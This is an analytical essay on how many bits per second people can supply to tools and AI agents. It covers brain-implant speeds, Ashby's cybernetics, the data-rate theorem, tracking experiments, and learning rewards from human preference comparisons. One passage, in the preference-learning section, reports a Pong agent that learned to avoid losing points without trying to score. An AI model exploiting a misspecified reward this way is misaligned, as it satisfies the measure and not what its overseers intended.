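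Zheng and Meister can accept most of these findings. They want to explain why the senses take in about 100 million times as much information as behaviour uses, and they write that doubling people's speed in one condition does not "even make a dent" in that ratio. This is a good defence of their puzzle about the brain, but doubling the rate matters more to someone directing a tool, who could convey 576,000 bits in an eight-hour day instead of 288,000. The ceiling is therefore not fixed at ten bits per second, and an average typist can plausibly double or triple their rate. But none of these experiments produced a sustained rate anywhere near 100 bits per second.

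### Musk's bandwidth argument

People who practice or use better codes still have to move their muscles, and Elon Musk wants to bypass that step with a brain implant. "You just can't communicate through your fingers," he said in remarks that Zheng and Meister quote. "It's just too slow." He says the long-term purpose of his company, Neuralink, is to create a connection fast enough for people to live in symbiosis with AI. His argument assumes that thoughts form much faster than muscles can express them.

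Zheng and Meister call this the Musk illusion. A person could do any one of about a thousand things in the next second, so it feels possible to do them all at once, but in practice people do them one after another. Zheng and Meister predict that with an implant, Musk's brain would communicate with the computer at about ten bits per second, so he could just as well use a telephone.

Angle, who writes for the implant maker Paradromics, also doubts that the body is the bottleneck. If each of 14 major groups of joints could take any of ten positions, ten times per second, describing a person's posture would take about 465 bits per second. The body could then express far more than people ever choose. The estimate is generous because a joint cannot jump to any position within a tenth of a second, but the recordings of the ballet dancer gave even higher rates.

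Part of the disagreement comes from the word "bandwidth", which Jiang uses at three levels. The first is recording capacity, which is what engineers usually mean and depends on how many electrodes an implant has and how finely they sample. The second is the number of neural states software can distinguish, which is far smaller than the recording capacity suggests. The third is the number of states the user confirms they meant to express, which is smaller still.

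The last step is necessary because people don't intend to communicate everything their brains do. Someone may think of several words before choosing one, or prepare a movement and then cancel it. An implant that records more of this activity can better guess what the user wants, but someone has to decide which guesses count, which is again a deliberate choice. Jiang expects diminishing returns because confirmation becomes the slow step once the signals are clean.

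Jiang supports this by pointing out that mammalian brains have grown several thousandfold in volume over evolution, while their main rhythms have kept similar frequencies. This may be because muscles work at similar speeds in all mammals and commands have to reach them in time. A brain that evolved to keep pace with muscles is unlikely to contain a stream of intentions thousands of times faster than behaviour. But the evidence is indirect and would not rule out a stream three or five times faster.

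A simple device may still not be enough. Angle compares an implant to a speed camera, which needs a sharp image to read a number plate even though the plate contains only a few dozen bits. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* shows how much a weak signal slows people down. With Brainfingers, a headband that needs no surgery, people managed only 0.3 to 0.5 bits per second, less than a tenth of what they reached with a mouse.

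### What implants achieve now

The implants with the best results record neurons in the parts of the cortex that control movement. When a paralysed person tries to move or speak, a trained program called the decoder turns their neural activity into letters, words or cursor movements.

For years, people with brain implants usually typed by moving a cursor over an on-screen keyboard. *Brain–Computer Interfaces with Intracortical Implants for Motor and Communication Functions Compensation*, a review, gives a top speed of about 40 characters per minute for this method. Researchers at Stanford more than doubled that with a different code, in which a man paralysed from the neck down imagined writing each letter by hand. He reached 90 characters per minute. According to Physics World's *‘Mental handwriting’*, the researchers think this worked because handwriting produces more varied neural activity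 than pointing in straight lines, which makes the letters easier to tell apart. Automatic correction by a language model then cut the error rate from 5.4% to 0.89%.

The 2026 typing result comes from BrainGate, a long-running clinical trial of implants. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) describes two participants, one with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling muscles, and one with a spinal cord injury in the neck. Both tried to move their fingers as if typing on a standard keyboard. Nature Asia (2026) reports that one reached 110 characters (22 words) per minute with 1.6% of words wrong, and the other reached 47 characters per minute. The decoder needed as few as 30 practice sentences.

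Nature Asia puts the faster speed at 81% of what able-bodied people manage on a smartphone, but that percentage depends heavily on the smartphone typing speed used for comparison. It would be 96% using the 115 characters per minute given in the review of intracortical implants, and 61% using the 36 words per minute given in *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*.

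Speech implants are faster. *Toward the Clinical Translation* lists one that reached 78 words per minute with a vocabulary of 1,024 words, and another that reached 62 with a vocabulary of 125,000. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* has the best evidence from daily life. It follows a man with ALS who used his implant at home for nearly two years with no researchers present. He produced almost two million words at an average of 56 per minute, rated 92% of his sentences as at least mostly correct, and kept a full-time job. In formal tests, the decoder got more than 99% of words right. He used the implant for more than 3,800 hours, but producing that many words at his average speed would take only about 580, so he spent most of the time doing something other than producing words at full speed.

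The table converts these speeds to bits per second at one bit per letter and five letters per word, the same method that gives ten bits per second for an expert typist.

| What the person does | Reported speed | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Moves a cursor over an on-screen keyboard | about 40 characters per minute | 0.7 |
| Attempts to type, slower BrainGate participant | 47 characters per minute | 0.8 |
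| Imagines handwriting | 90 characters per minute | 1.5 |
| Attempts to type, faster BrainGate participant | 110 characters per minute | 1.8 |
| Attempts to speak, at home | 56 words per minute | 4.7 |
| Attempts to speak, 125,000-word vocabulary | 62 words per minute | 5.2 |
| Attempts to speak, 1,024-word vocabulary | 78 words per minute | 6.5 |
| Speaks normally, without an implant | 160 words per minute | 13.3 |

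Implants that control movement are harder to place on this scale. *A high-performance brain–computer interface for finger decoding and quadcopter game control* describes a paralysed man who moved virtual fingers to 76 targets per minute and used them to fly a simulated drone. At that pace, he would have had to choose among about 240 equally likely targets with each movement to reach ten bits per second. Neuralink reported in 2024 that its first user had scored 8 bits per second in a game of clicking squares on a grid. The score is calculated as if every square were equally likely, so it can be compared with pointing rates but not with the text rates in the table.

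These gains are very large for people who cannot speak or type. Jean-Dominique Bauby spent ten months dictating his memoir, which would take less than 11 hours at 56 words per minute.

### Why these results do not settle the matter for healthy users

None of the text implants reaches ten bits per second. That fits Zheng and Meister's prediction but barely tests it, because the device may be limiting the user. Jiang lists noisy signals, limited coverage of the brain and recordings that become unstable over time. ScienceBlog reports that the BrainGate typing decoder drifts and needs recalibrating. The increase from 40 characters per minute with cursor typing to 90 came from a code that was easier to decode, so cursor typing was well below what a user could manage.

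The two BrainGate typists were also still learning. Neither could touch-type before becoming paralysed, according to ScienceBlog, so they had to learn the keyboard layout through the implant. *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex* followed one of them, a man in his 40s, and found that his neural activity became more compact as his typing improved. Their speeds may rise with practice, and two people are too few to show what is typical.

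Another reason the results cannot show whether Musk or his critics are right is that the decoders pick up attempts to speak, write or type. Someone attempting to speak still plans the words one after another, much as they would with a working mouth. The implant bypasses the muscles but not this planning, so current devices would mostly miss any faster stream of thought behind it.

In a fair test, users would receive material they could not predict and convey it through the implant, and only what they confirmed as correct would count. The result would support Musk only if the rate were well above the 13 bits per second of ordinary speech. Ideally, the same people would do the test by voice and by implant, but participants in these trials have paralysis that can justify brain surgery.

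Even a positive result might not mean that people with implants achieve much more. In *Bandwidth Is Not the Bottleneck*, mdserruya argues that bonobos and humans have roughly the same capacity for input and output, so a bonobo with a perfect implant "remains a bonobo". This is a good argument against the view that bandwidth creates intelligence, but it does not show that a faster connection would be useless to a person who already knows what to say.

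Zheng and Meister think that most paralysed people, who can still speak, would do better to use their voices. Angle replies that many of them want to move a limb themselves rather than have a machine do things for them. Their wish is a good reason to build implants with more electrodes, but it concerns how acting feels to them, not how fast they can choose.

For a healthy person who spends the day directing AI agents, a microphone is currently a better interface than a brain implant. Speech runs at 160 words per minute and the home implant at 56, so switching to the implant would cut the instructions they could give to about a third.

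## Working out how many bits a steering task needs

An implant is slower than a microphone, but whether that matters depends on the tool. Both devices are fast enough for a tool that needs one bit per second from its user and too slow for one that needs 15. Engineers who design autopilots and networked machines have worked out how to calculate the rate a tool needs, and their results apply equally to human and mechanical controllers.

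### Having enough responses for the disturbances

W. Ross Ashby was a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) gives the example of a press photographer who has to photograph twenty subjects, each needing a different exposure and distance. The camera must have at least twenty settings, or some of the pictures will come out wrong.

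Ashby generalised this with a game played on a table of outcomes. A disturbance picks a row, the controller sees the row and picks a column, and the entry where they cross is the outcome. Suppose the table has nine rows and three columns, and no outcome appears twice in the same column. To get the same outcome in different rows, the controller has to use a different column for each, so it can get any one outcome in at most three rows. The nine rows therefore produce at least 9/3, or three, different outcomes.

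Ashby called the number of different possibilities "variety" and usually measured it in bits. The law of requisite variety is then

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses).

In the example, the disturbances have log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits of variety and the responses have log₂ 3 = 1.58, so at least 1.58 bits remain in the outcomes. The law comes from counting entries in a table, so it will hold for any new device.

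It does make two assumptions. The controller must know the disturbance before responding, and no single response may produce the same outcome for two disturbances. The second often fails, so Ashby gave a more general version for tables in which each outcome appears k times in a column:

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − log₂ k − V(responses).

In one of his tables, one response gives the desired outcome for four of the five possible disturbances, and a second response covers the fifth. Choosing between two responses takes one bit, which is enough here to handle 2.3 bits of disturbance. A tortoise needs no response to most bites and blows because its shell stops them, whereas a fencer without armour has to parry each thrust.

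*The Law of Requisite Variety*, a later commentary, objects to Ashby's slogan that only variety can destroy variety, because a bacterium finds food and avoids poison with just two actions, making random movements more often or less often. This is a fair objection to the slogan, but the version with k already allows for surroundings in which one response suits many situations. The bacterium also chooses repeatedly, so its behaviour over an hour has far more than one bit of variety.

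One of Ashby's exercises describes a general who can give orders at close to ten bits per second. He faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits per day. He can dictate 500 bits per minute (8.3 per second) for 12 hours a day. That gives him 360,000 bits, about one twenty-eighth of what he would need to answer every manoeuvre separately. The person who directs AI agents for eight hours at ten bits per second can send a similar amount, 288,000 bits. Neither can control everything in detail, but they may not need to if many situations call for the same order, or if subordinates can deal with the rest.

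### What a controller gains by looking

Ashby's controller always sees the disturbance. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, calculate how much that observation is worth. Their bound is

ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X;C).

Here ΔH(closed) is the entropy that a controller removes from a system when it can observe the system, and ΔH(open) is the most it could remove without observing it. I(X;C) is how many bits the observation gives the controller about the system's state. Each bit of observation therefore lets the controller remove at most one extra bit of entropy.

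Suppose a switch is equally likely to be on or off, and a controller can either flip it or leave it alone. Flipping a switch in an unknown position leaves it in an unknown position, so ΔH(open) is zero. A controller that looks first gains one bit and can turn the switch off every time, which lowers the entropy from one bit to zero. If the controller also had a button that turned the switch off from either position, it could remove the whole bit without looking. Similarly, someone using a tool that can restore a saved version of a document can get back to a known state without finding out what went wrong.

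The bound applies to any kind of system, but it covers only part of control. A switch that is always in the wrong position has no entropy, yet it is not well controlled. Touchette and Lloyd therefore describe the ability to limit entropy as a prerequisite for control.

They also apply the bound to a chaotic system, in which small differences grow quickly. Suppose every action open to the controller at least doubles the range of positions the system might be in. Without observation, uncertainty rises by at least one bit per step, so the controller needs at least one bit of observation per step to keep the uncertainty from growing. To hold the system within a given range, the controller has to measure the position to within half that range.

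### The data-rate theorem

For linear systems, there is an exact minimum number of bits. In the simplest linear system, the error at each step is the previous error multiplied by a fixed factor a, plus the controller's correction. If a is 3, an uncorrected error triples at every step.

Suppose the controller's only information is that the error lies somewhere in an interval of width w. One step stretches the interval to width |a|w. A message of R bits can identify which of 2ᴿ equal pieces contains the error. The controller then moves the centre of that piece to the target, which leaves an uncertainty of |a|w/2ᴿ. This is smaller than w only if 2ᴿ is greater than |a|, so R must exceed log₂ |a|.

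A system with several independent ways of going wrong has a growth factor for each, and the requirements add up:

R > Σ log₂ |aᵢ|, counting only factors with |aᵢ| > 1.

If three errors are multiplied by 4, 2 and 0.5 at each step, the controller needs more than 2 + 1 = 3 bits per step. The factor of 0.5 adds nothing to the total because that error dies away by itself. This result is the data-rate theorem. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) credits Tatikonda and Mitter with one of its more general forms. It credits versions for systems disturbed by noise to Nair and Evans, and to Sahai and Mitter.

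In its basic form, the theorem assumes that the controller has the system's exact equations, receives every message correctly and can push hard enough to correct any error. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) extends it to controllers that have only approximate equations. *Feedback Data Rates for Nonlinear Systems*, by Nair, Evans and colleagues, extends it to certain nonlinear systems. Even when every assumption holds, the theorem gives only the data rate needed to stop errors from growing without limit. Keeping errors small, or following a target that moves unpredictably, requires a higher data rate.

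Most things that people steer move continuously rather than in steps. For these, Khojasteh, Tallapragada and colleagues (2017), in *Time-triggering versus event-triggering control over communication channels*, give the condition

R > Σ λᵢ / ln 2 bits per second,

where each λᵢ is the rate at which one kind of error grows. An error that grows at rate λ doubles every (ln 2)/λ seconds, so the theorem requires one bit per doubling. Ten bits per second are just enough to keep up with an error that doubles every tenth of a second.

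### Why a large ship can need fewer bits than a bicycle

Weight, cost and horsepower do not appear in any of these formulas. Suppose the heading error of a loaded tanker doubles every minute when nobody touches the wheel. Keeping the ship on course then takes at least one bit per minute, or 0.017 bits per second. A stationary bicycle with its rider falls sideways roughly like an upside-down pendulum. If their centre of mass is a metre above the ground, the lean grows at √(9.8/1) = 3.1 per second, and keeping them upright takes at least 4.5 bits per second, about 270 times as much as the tanker. (A moving bicycle partly steadies itself and needs less.)

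A helmsman also has to deal with gusts, currents and traffic, which the tanker figure leaves out. Another of Ashby's exercises gives a rough upper limit for all of these together. The crew can order one of nine engine speeds every five seconds and set the wheel to one of fifty positions every second. These two controls carry at most (log₂ 9)/5 + log₂ 50 = 6.3 bits per second, and a ship with ten times the cargo could use the same ones. Experience shows that they are normally sufficient, so we can conclude that handling a ship at sea seldom takes more than 6.3 bits per second.

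A more powerful tool requires more bits per second from its user only if it makes events happen faster or the task is less predictable. A driver who doubles the speed of a car, for example, meets twice as many bends per minute and has to supply about twice as many bits per second to stay on the same road.

People also seem to adjust their rate to the task. Lam and Zénon (2021), in *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, asked 11 people to follow a moving target with a joystick and varied how predictably it moved. They separated people's corrections to surprises from the movements they could make by predicting the target. The corrections carried between 1 and 12 bits per second, and the rate rose as the target became less predictable. A person who produces two bits per second may therefore be doing an easy task rather than reaching their limit.

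### Losing control at seven to ten bits per second

Jex, McDonnell and Phatak (1966), in *A "Critical" Tracking Task for Manual Control Research*, gave people an unstable system to hold steady by hand. In this critical tracking task, any error grows at a rate λ, which the apparatus gradually increases until the person loses control.

People usually fail when λ reaches about 5 to 7 per second. At 5 per second an error doubles every 0.14 seconds, and at 7 per second it doubles every 0.10 seconds. By the data-rate theorem, holding the system steady takes at least 5/0.693 = 7.2 bits per second when λ is 5 and 7/0.693 = 10.1 bits per second when λ is 7.

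These numbers are close to the ten-bit ceiling, though the method behind them doesn't involve counting letters or shuffled cards. People must be able to supply at least seven bits per second in a task of this kind, or they would lose control sooner. But a shortage of bits may not be what causes the failure, because reaction delay predicts almost the same breaking point.

Suppose a person always pushes back in proportion to the error they saw τ seconds ago. Too weak a push lets the error keep growing, while too strong a push overshoots because the error has changed in the meantime. As the growth rate λ rises, the range of workable strengths shrinks, and it vanishes when λτ = 1. A person with a delay of 0.2 seconds therefore fails at λ = 5, and one with a delay of 0.14 seconds fails at about λ = 7, however many bits per second they can supply.

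Jex and colleagues concluded that the breaking point depends mainly on the person's effective time delay. Lam and Zénon's measurements make this plausible. Ten of their 11 participants took about 230 to 270 milliseconds to respond to what they saw, and the other took about 380. At 250 milliseconds, the simple rule puts the breaking point at 4 per second. People achieve somewhat more than this, which may be because the joystick added to the delay or because people can anticipate.

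Delay can also raise the number of bits needed. The timing of an action can carry as much information as the action itself. If a sensor reports only when an error crosses a known threshold, the moment of the report reveals the size of the error. Khojasteh and colleagues show that, with no delay, such a system can work with an arbitrarily low bit rate. This advantage shrinks as the delay grows. Once the delay reaches one doubling time, the timing information is out of date and the sensor has to send more bits than the basic theorem requires. In the critical tracking task, human delays are longer than the doubling time of 0.10 to 0.14 seconds, so timing is unlikely to make up for a person's shortage of bits.

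### An experiment to separate delay from rate

Psychologists could test which limit applies by delaying the display by 0.1 seconds without making it less detailed. By the simple rule, someone who normally fails at λ = 6 has a delay of 0.17 seconds. The extra 0.1 seconds should lower their breaking point to 1/0.27, or about 3.7. If bits were the only limit, it should stay near 6.

They could also ask the person to steady two unstable systems at once, for example by keeping a dot centred both vertically and horizontally. The bits needed for the two directions add up, so a person limited by rate should fail when each reaches about λ = 3. A person limited only by delay could manage nearly λ = 6 in both directions, since reacting late in one does not make them react later in the other. A drop in performance would be harder to interpret if the person had to look back and forth between two displays,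 because switching takes time.

Nakahira, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures and speed-accuracy trade-offs in sensorimotor control*, ran an experiment of this general kind. People used a gaming wheel to follow a winding trail that scrolled down a screen. In some runs the researchers delayed the display. In others they allowed the wheel only a limited number of positions, which restricts the bits it can carry, and sometimes they did both. In their model, the worst error is

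max(0, T) + 1/(2ᴿ − 1),

where R is the number of bits per time step, and the error is in units of the largest disturbance that one step can bring. T is the total delay in steps, less any advance warning the person gets.

With one bit per step, the shortage of bits adds 1 unit of error. With two bits it adds 0.33, with three 0.14 and with five only 0.03. Each step of delay adds 1 unit, however many bits are available. Beyond the first few bits, reacting one step sooner therefore reduces the error much more than adding bits does. The experiment averaged errors from only four people, so it is better evidence that the two limits can be separated than of the exact size of either.

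Delay can matter just as much in slower tasks. Suppose an AI agent builds on a mistaken assumption, and the amount of affected code doubles every ten minutes. If the theorem applied, one bit every ten minutes would be enough to contain the mistake. But a person who checked only once an hour would find 64 times as much code to undo, and typing faster would not help. Software is not a linear system, and the doubling time is invented, so the example shows only that a correction can require very little information and that making it late can add a lot of work.

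### What changes when the tool corrects itself

People do much of their steering by reflex. Nakahira and colleagues also compared runs in which a motor jolted the wheel, runs in which the trail had bends, and runs with both. The errors in the combined runs were close to the sum of the errors from jolts alone and from bends alone, although the correlation was only moderate, at 0.57. The researchers take this as a sign that fast reflexes handle the jolts while slower planning follows the trail. If so, the rider does not have to make a deliberate choice for every jolt.

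Ashby describes how a machine can take over corrections in the same way. Someone wants to keep a water bath at a fixed temperature and has to correct it 100 times a day. Each correction is a one-bit choice between warmer and cooler, so a year's corrections come to 36,500 bits. If that person can build a thermostat with choices worth 1,000 bits, it will make corrections worth about 36 times as many bits in a year. Ashby hoped to amplify intelligence in a similar way.

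A thermostat mostly saves its owner trouble, since anyone could handle 36,500 bits spread over a year. In another of Ashby's cases, the mains voltage fluctuates hundreds of times a second and could disturb a piece of equipment. No person could correct that by hand, but the owner only has to pick a voltage stabiliser from a catalogue of three, a choice of 1.6 bits.

This is consistent with the law of requisite variety, because the bits that the user doesn't supply come from the manufacturer's design and the device's surroundings. A thermostat measures the temperature directly, so its owner never has to report it.

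A tool that steadies itself also gives its user more time to respond. In *Fixed-Base Simulator Study of the Effect of Time Delays in Visual Cues*, Queijo and Riley asked pilots in a NASA simulator to track another aircraft while the picture lagged by 0.047 to 0.297 seconds. They tested 17 aircraft configurations, and pilots tolerated longer delays in the ones that handled better. A side task kept the pilots fully occupied, so they could not make up for a poor aircraft by working harder.

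Even when a tool handles the disturbances, its user has to tell it what to aim for. Ashby showed that a perfect regulator gives whoever sets its target complete control over the outcome. The user then needs to supply bits only as fast as the target changes. Someone who picks one of eight temperatures for the water bath every hour supplies three bits per hour, however much the weather changes.

This saving covers only disturbances that the designers anticipated and goals the tool already has. A thermostat keeps heating when the bath springs a leak, unless someone has fitted a leak sensor, and it cannot detect that its owner now wants to cool the sample quickly. Likewise, an AI agent that runs tests after every change can correct errors that the tests detect, but if a customer changes their mind about what the program should do, someone has to tell the agent. Those instructions are the new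 information in Loosmore's formula for leverage.

### Signs that the rate is the limit

If a person is limited by bits per second, they should make more errors as events speed up and fewer as events slow down. Ashby mentions a railway signalman who could easily handle any one train but has several arriving together. If he makes mistakes when the trains come close together but not when the same trains are spread over twice the time, he knows what to do but lacks the time to do it.

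Slowing a task down also helps people whose problem is delay, because less happens before they react. Advance warning can help distinguish delay from a shortage of bits. In Nakahira and colleagues' model, enough warning cancels the delay completely but leaves the error from limited bits unchanged. If a driver can see the road far ahead and still makes more errors as the bends come faster, delay is an unlikely explanation. If seeing farther ahead removes the errors, the driver had enough bits but was receiving them too late.

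Throughput can also help show whether people have reached their limit. Lam and Zénon's participants supplied more bits as the target became less predictable, so they had capacity to spare at the easier levels. If a person had reached their limit, their rate would stay flat and their errors would grow as the task got harder. Detecting this requires measuring both the rate and the errors.

Someone directing twenty AI agents can try a version of this without any equipment. They can give the same agents the same tasks but make each agent wait twice as long before it returns, which leaves 12 seconds for each reply instead of six. If the resulting software is no better, a faster way of giving instructions is unlikely to improve it either.

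## Working out what one choice can set in motion

At ten bits per second, a person who has twelve seconds for each agent instead of six can send it 120 bits instead of 60. Whether the extra bits help depends on what the agent can do with them. Critics of the ten-bit argument reply that people choose from an option set, which is all the results available to them, including those a tool has prepared. A result can be far more elaborate than the choice that selects it, so someone who chooses slowly may still achieve a lot. If the critics are right, the strong version of premise 2 fails, because a tool's benefit need not grow in proportion to the bits of direction it receives.

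### Words as entries in a shared codebook

Xie and Alanwar explain how a few bits can do so much by comparing language to a codebook, a lookup table that both people in a conversation already hold. A word only points to an entry, and the listener supplies the content. Someone who hears "car" pictures a box on four wheels because they already know what cars look like. A photograph of a car takes up a few hundred thousand bytes. A 20-year-old American knows about 42,000 dictionary words, so picking one of them takes at most log₂ 42,000 = 15.4 bits, or less than two bytes.

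This low figure does not include the years that people spend learning the table. They only have to learn it once, and afterwards each message takes almost no effort.

Mathematicians deliberately add to their codebook by writing definitions. A definition gives a short name to a long expression, and later definitions can use that name. In Mathlib, a library of mathematics written in the proof language Lean, definitions stay about the same length however many layers of earlier definitions they build on. If every name were spelled out, their length would grow exponentially with the number of layers. For example, if each definition used the one before it twice, after twenty layers a single line would stand for about a million copies of the original expression.

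An AI image generator can rebuild a realistic picture from a caption and a little extra data, using 0.003 bits per pixel. At that rate, a picture of a million pixels takes 3,000 bits, which a person could convey in five minutes at ten bits per second. The uncompressed original takes 24 million bits at the usual 24 per pixel. This kind of compression loses much of the original's detail, and the generator fills in plausible detail instead, so the result resembles the original but doesn't match it.

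The sender and receiver may also hold different tables without knowing it. Xie and Alanwar cite a study that found 5 to 13 measurably different meanings of common nouns such as "penguin" among 100 people, who each assumed that the others meant the same thing they did. Practicing together helps. In another experiment, pairs of people repeatedly described the same abstract figures to each other, and one description shrank from a whole sentence about someone skating with both arms stuck out to "the ice skater".

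### Goals that unfold into movement

Jiang applies a similar idea to the body. Choosing a goal takes few bits, and the trained body supplies the details, as it does for the skilled cube solver. Jiang uses piano playing to show that the content of such a command depends on the body that receives it. Copying a pattern of brain activity from one pianist to another would not transfer the skill, because the pattern would also have to fit the second pianist's hands, muscles and ways of correcting mistakes.

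People train their own bodies for years, so what a body does without instructions usually suits its owner. But manufacturers design most tools for many people at once, so the details a tool supplies may not suit any of them particularly well.

### Ashby's amplifier for intelligence

Ashby argued in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* that solving problems is largely, and perhaps entirely, a matter of appropriate selection. Someone solving a puzzle has to pick one element out of a set, and a child taking an intelligence test may have to pick the right word for an object. If intellectual power is the power to select appropriately, and machines can help people select, then machines can also increase intellectual power.

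Ashby used "amplifier" to mean a device that draws on another source of supply. A crane driver's hand contributes nothing to lifting the load, because coal or oil supplies the energy. The thermostat in the water bath amplifies its owner's choices in the same sense.

A short series of choices can also search an enormous set. Ashby asked how long it would take to find one particular atom in the visible universe, which by his count has about 10⁷³. Testing a million atoms per second would take up to 10⁶⁷ seconds. Asking once per second which half of the remaining atoms contains the right one would take about 243 seconds (log₂ 10⁷³), or just over four minutes. At ten bits per second, it would take about 24 seconds.

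The method works only if there is a way to answer the question about each half. Ashby's other example is a machine with 50 inputs that can each take 25 values, which gives nearly as many combinations as there are atoms in the universe. An operator can set the inputs one at a time if each controls a separate part, but if the right value for one depends on all the others, the operator may have to try whole combinations. Someone directing an AI agent faces the same difficulty. They can settle the login page and the payment page separately, but a change to how the program stores data may affect every page.

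Ashby's arithmetic is sound, but his account of intelligence is incomplete. Selecting the wrong element takes as many bits as selecting the right one, so the number of bits does not measure whether a selection is appropriate.

### A backflip from 900 comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, taught a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip without programming the movement or showing it an example. The robot began by moving at random. From time to time, a person watched two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. A program used the answers to fit a reward function, a formula that scores the robot's behaviour at each moment. It assumed that the person would prefer clip 1 with probability

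P = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂),

where r₁ and r₂ are the total scores of the two clips. A learning algorithm then changed the robot's movements to raise its score, and the person compared new clips.

After a person made 900 comparisons in less than an hour, the robot could flip, land upright and repeat the movement. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) counts this as about 900 bits. An answer the program could have predicted gives less than one bit, so the real total was probably lower. Even at a full bit per answer, the person supplied only about a quarter of a bit per second. The robot meanwhile practiced for about 70 hours of simulated time, which ran much faster than real time.

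The researchers also wrote a reward function by hand, which took two hours and produced a less elegant flip. The formula they published has six short lines, about 200 characters, which an expert could type in 20 seconds. Typing speed therefore had almost no effect on how long the work took. They presumably spent most of the two hours working out what to write.

The timing of the comparisons mattered as well as their number. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the feedback at the start of training, the reward function captured only part of the goal. In Pong, this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but did not try to score, which led to very long rallies.

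Developers have since used human comparisons to train language models. In robotics, *Preference Transformer* (2023) reports that the same kind of simulated robot did a double backflip after training on 300 comparisons. A reward function that scored each moment separately failed at this, because a single moment doesn't show how many times the robot has turned.

Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, moved from simulation to a real drone weighing 220 grams. After one person made 1,000 comparisons, the drone flew continuous loops. The whole process, including training, took 4 hours and 43 minutes. The same person had earlier written a reward formula for the loops, but their choices matched it in only 60.7% of comparisons, when guessing would match it in 50%. Drones trained on the formula could also fly loops, so the comparisons mainly captured qualities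 the formula missed, such as smoothness and timing. Because only one person judged the flights, we can't tell from this experiment whether other people would have preferred the same ones.

### Whole sentences from initials

People judging a backflip only have to recognise what they want, whereas someone typing a sentence has to convey what they already have in mind. *Using Large Language Models to Accelerate Communication* (Cai, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2023) presents SpeakFaster, a system for people with ALS who type by looking at letters on a screen. The user types only the first letter of each word, and a language model suggests five possible sentences. For "ishpitb", one of them might be "I saw him play in the bedroom". If the right sentence is missing, the user can spell out one or more words, or replace a single wrong word.

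The sentence has 29 characters including spaces, or about 29 bits at one bit each. The seven initials can carry up to 7 × 4.7 = 33 bits, and a choice among five suggestions adds up to 2.3, so the user's input can account for all the information in the sentence. SpeakFaster packs the same information into fewer actions because initials are harder to predict than the later letters of a word.

How much one choice can set in motion also depends on how much of the conversation the model already has. In a simulation with short sentences, the model could work out about two-thirds of them from the first letter of each word when it had the earlier conversation, but only about half as many when it did not. An ideal user saved 66% of keystrokes, compared with 48% on an ordinary predictive keyboard.

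One man with ALS copied scripted dialogue at 6.54 words per minute with SpeakFaster and 4.05 with his usual keyboard, a gain of 61%. In free conversation he gained 46%, but there were too few sentences to rule out chance. A second man reached 10.4 words per minute with SpeakFaster in test conversations, 29% above the 8.1 he averaged in daily life, though the two settings may not be comparable.

Nineteen people who typed by hand on a phone also saved many keystrokes, but on average they typed no faster. Their speed rose 13% with scripted text and fell 10% when they made up their own, partly because they had to read the suggestions. Each keystroke took them about half a second, whereas the first man with ALS needed 3.5 to 5 seconds. At one bit per letter, even 10.4 words per minute is only 0.9 bits per second. SpeakFaster helps people whose actions are slow, but it provides no evidence that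 anyone can steer at more than ten bits per second.

### The best of two, a thousand or a million

To see how much selection helps, suppose the quality of a tool's results follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. The user looks at N results and always recognises the best one. On average, it will be better than a randomly chosen result by the amounts below, given in standard deviations, a measure of how widely results vary.

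| Number of options | Bits in the choice | Average gain in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 32 | 5 | 2.1 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 3.2 |
| about 1 million | 20 | 4.9 |
| about 1 billion | 30 | 6.1 |

The first ten bits add 3.2 standard deviations, the next ten add 1.6, and the next ten add only 1.2. The total gain from b bits is at most 1.18√b, so doubling the gain takes roughly four times as many bits. Value is therefore not proportional to the number of bits, even ignoring the work of examining a million options.

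A better tool can improve results as much as a lot of choosing can. If a new version's average result is 3.2 standard deviations above the old version's, its user gets, without choosing, a result as good as the old version gave when the user made a ten-bit choice to pick the best of 1,024 results.

These diminishing returns apply to a single choice from a growing set of options, but not to separate choices about unrelated things. Picking the better of two results for each of ten unrelated tasks also takes ten bits, and gains 10 × 0.56 = 5.6 standard deviations in total. Someone who can make twice as many such choices in a day gains twice as much. A faster rate could therefore greatly benefit a person with many separate matters to decide, though it would help a person refining one result much less.

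The result also depends on assuming a bell curve. Suppose instead that results twice as good are always a quarter as common, which may be closer to the truth for inventions or business ideas. The value of the best of N results then grows roughly with √N, so ten more bits multiply it by about 32. In such a field, later bits can be worth far more than the first ones.

### What a 1,000-word instruction leaves open

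With b bits, a person can distinguish at most 2ᵇ options, however complex each one is. Suppose someone writes a 1,000-word instruction for a program of 100,000 lines. At one bit per letter and five letters per word, the instruction carries 5,000 bits, which take a little over eight minutes to convey at ten bits per second. Those bits can distinguish up to 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ programs, a number with 1,506 digits.

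The program contains much more information than the instruction. At 40 characters per line it has 4 million characters, and at one bit per character (a guess based on English) specifying it takes 4 million bits. The instruction supplies one in every 800 of those bits. The person would have to work at ten bits per second for 14 eight-hour days, without a pause, to supply them all.

A tool's defaults determine what it does about everything its user leaves unspecified. An AI agent that writes the program has to choose variable names, the wording of error messages and what happens when a customer enters an impossible date, whether or not the user has thought about them.

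Many of the 4 million bits make no difference to the user, but suppose that 20,000 yes-or-no decisions do. If the agent knows nothing about what the user wants, settling them all takes 20,000 bits, four times what the instruction carries. If the agent's defaults are right 96% of the time, each decision has an entropy of about 0.24 bits, and an ideal code could settle them all with about 4,850 bits.

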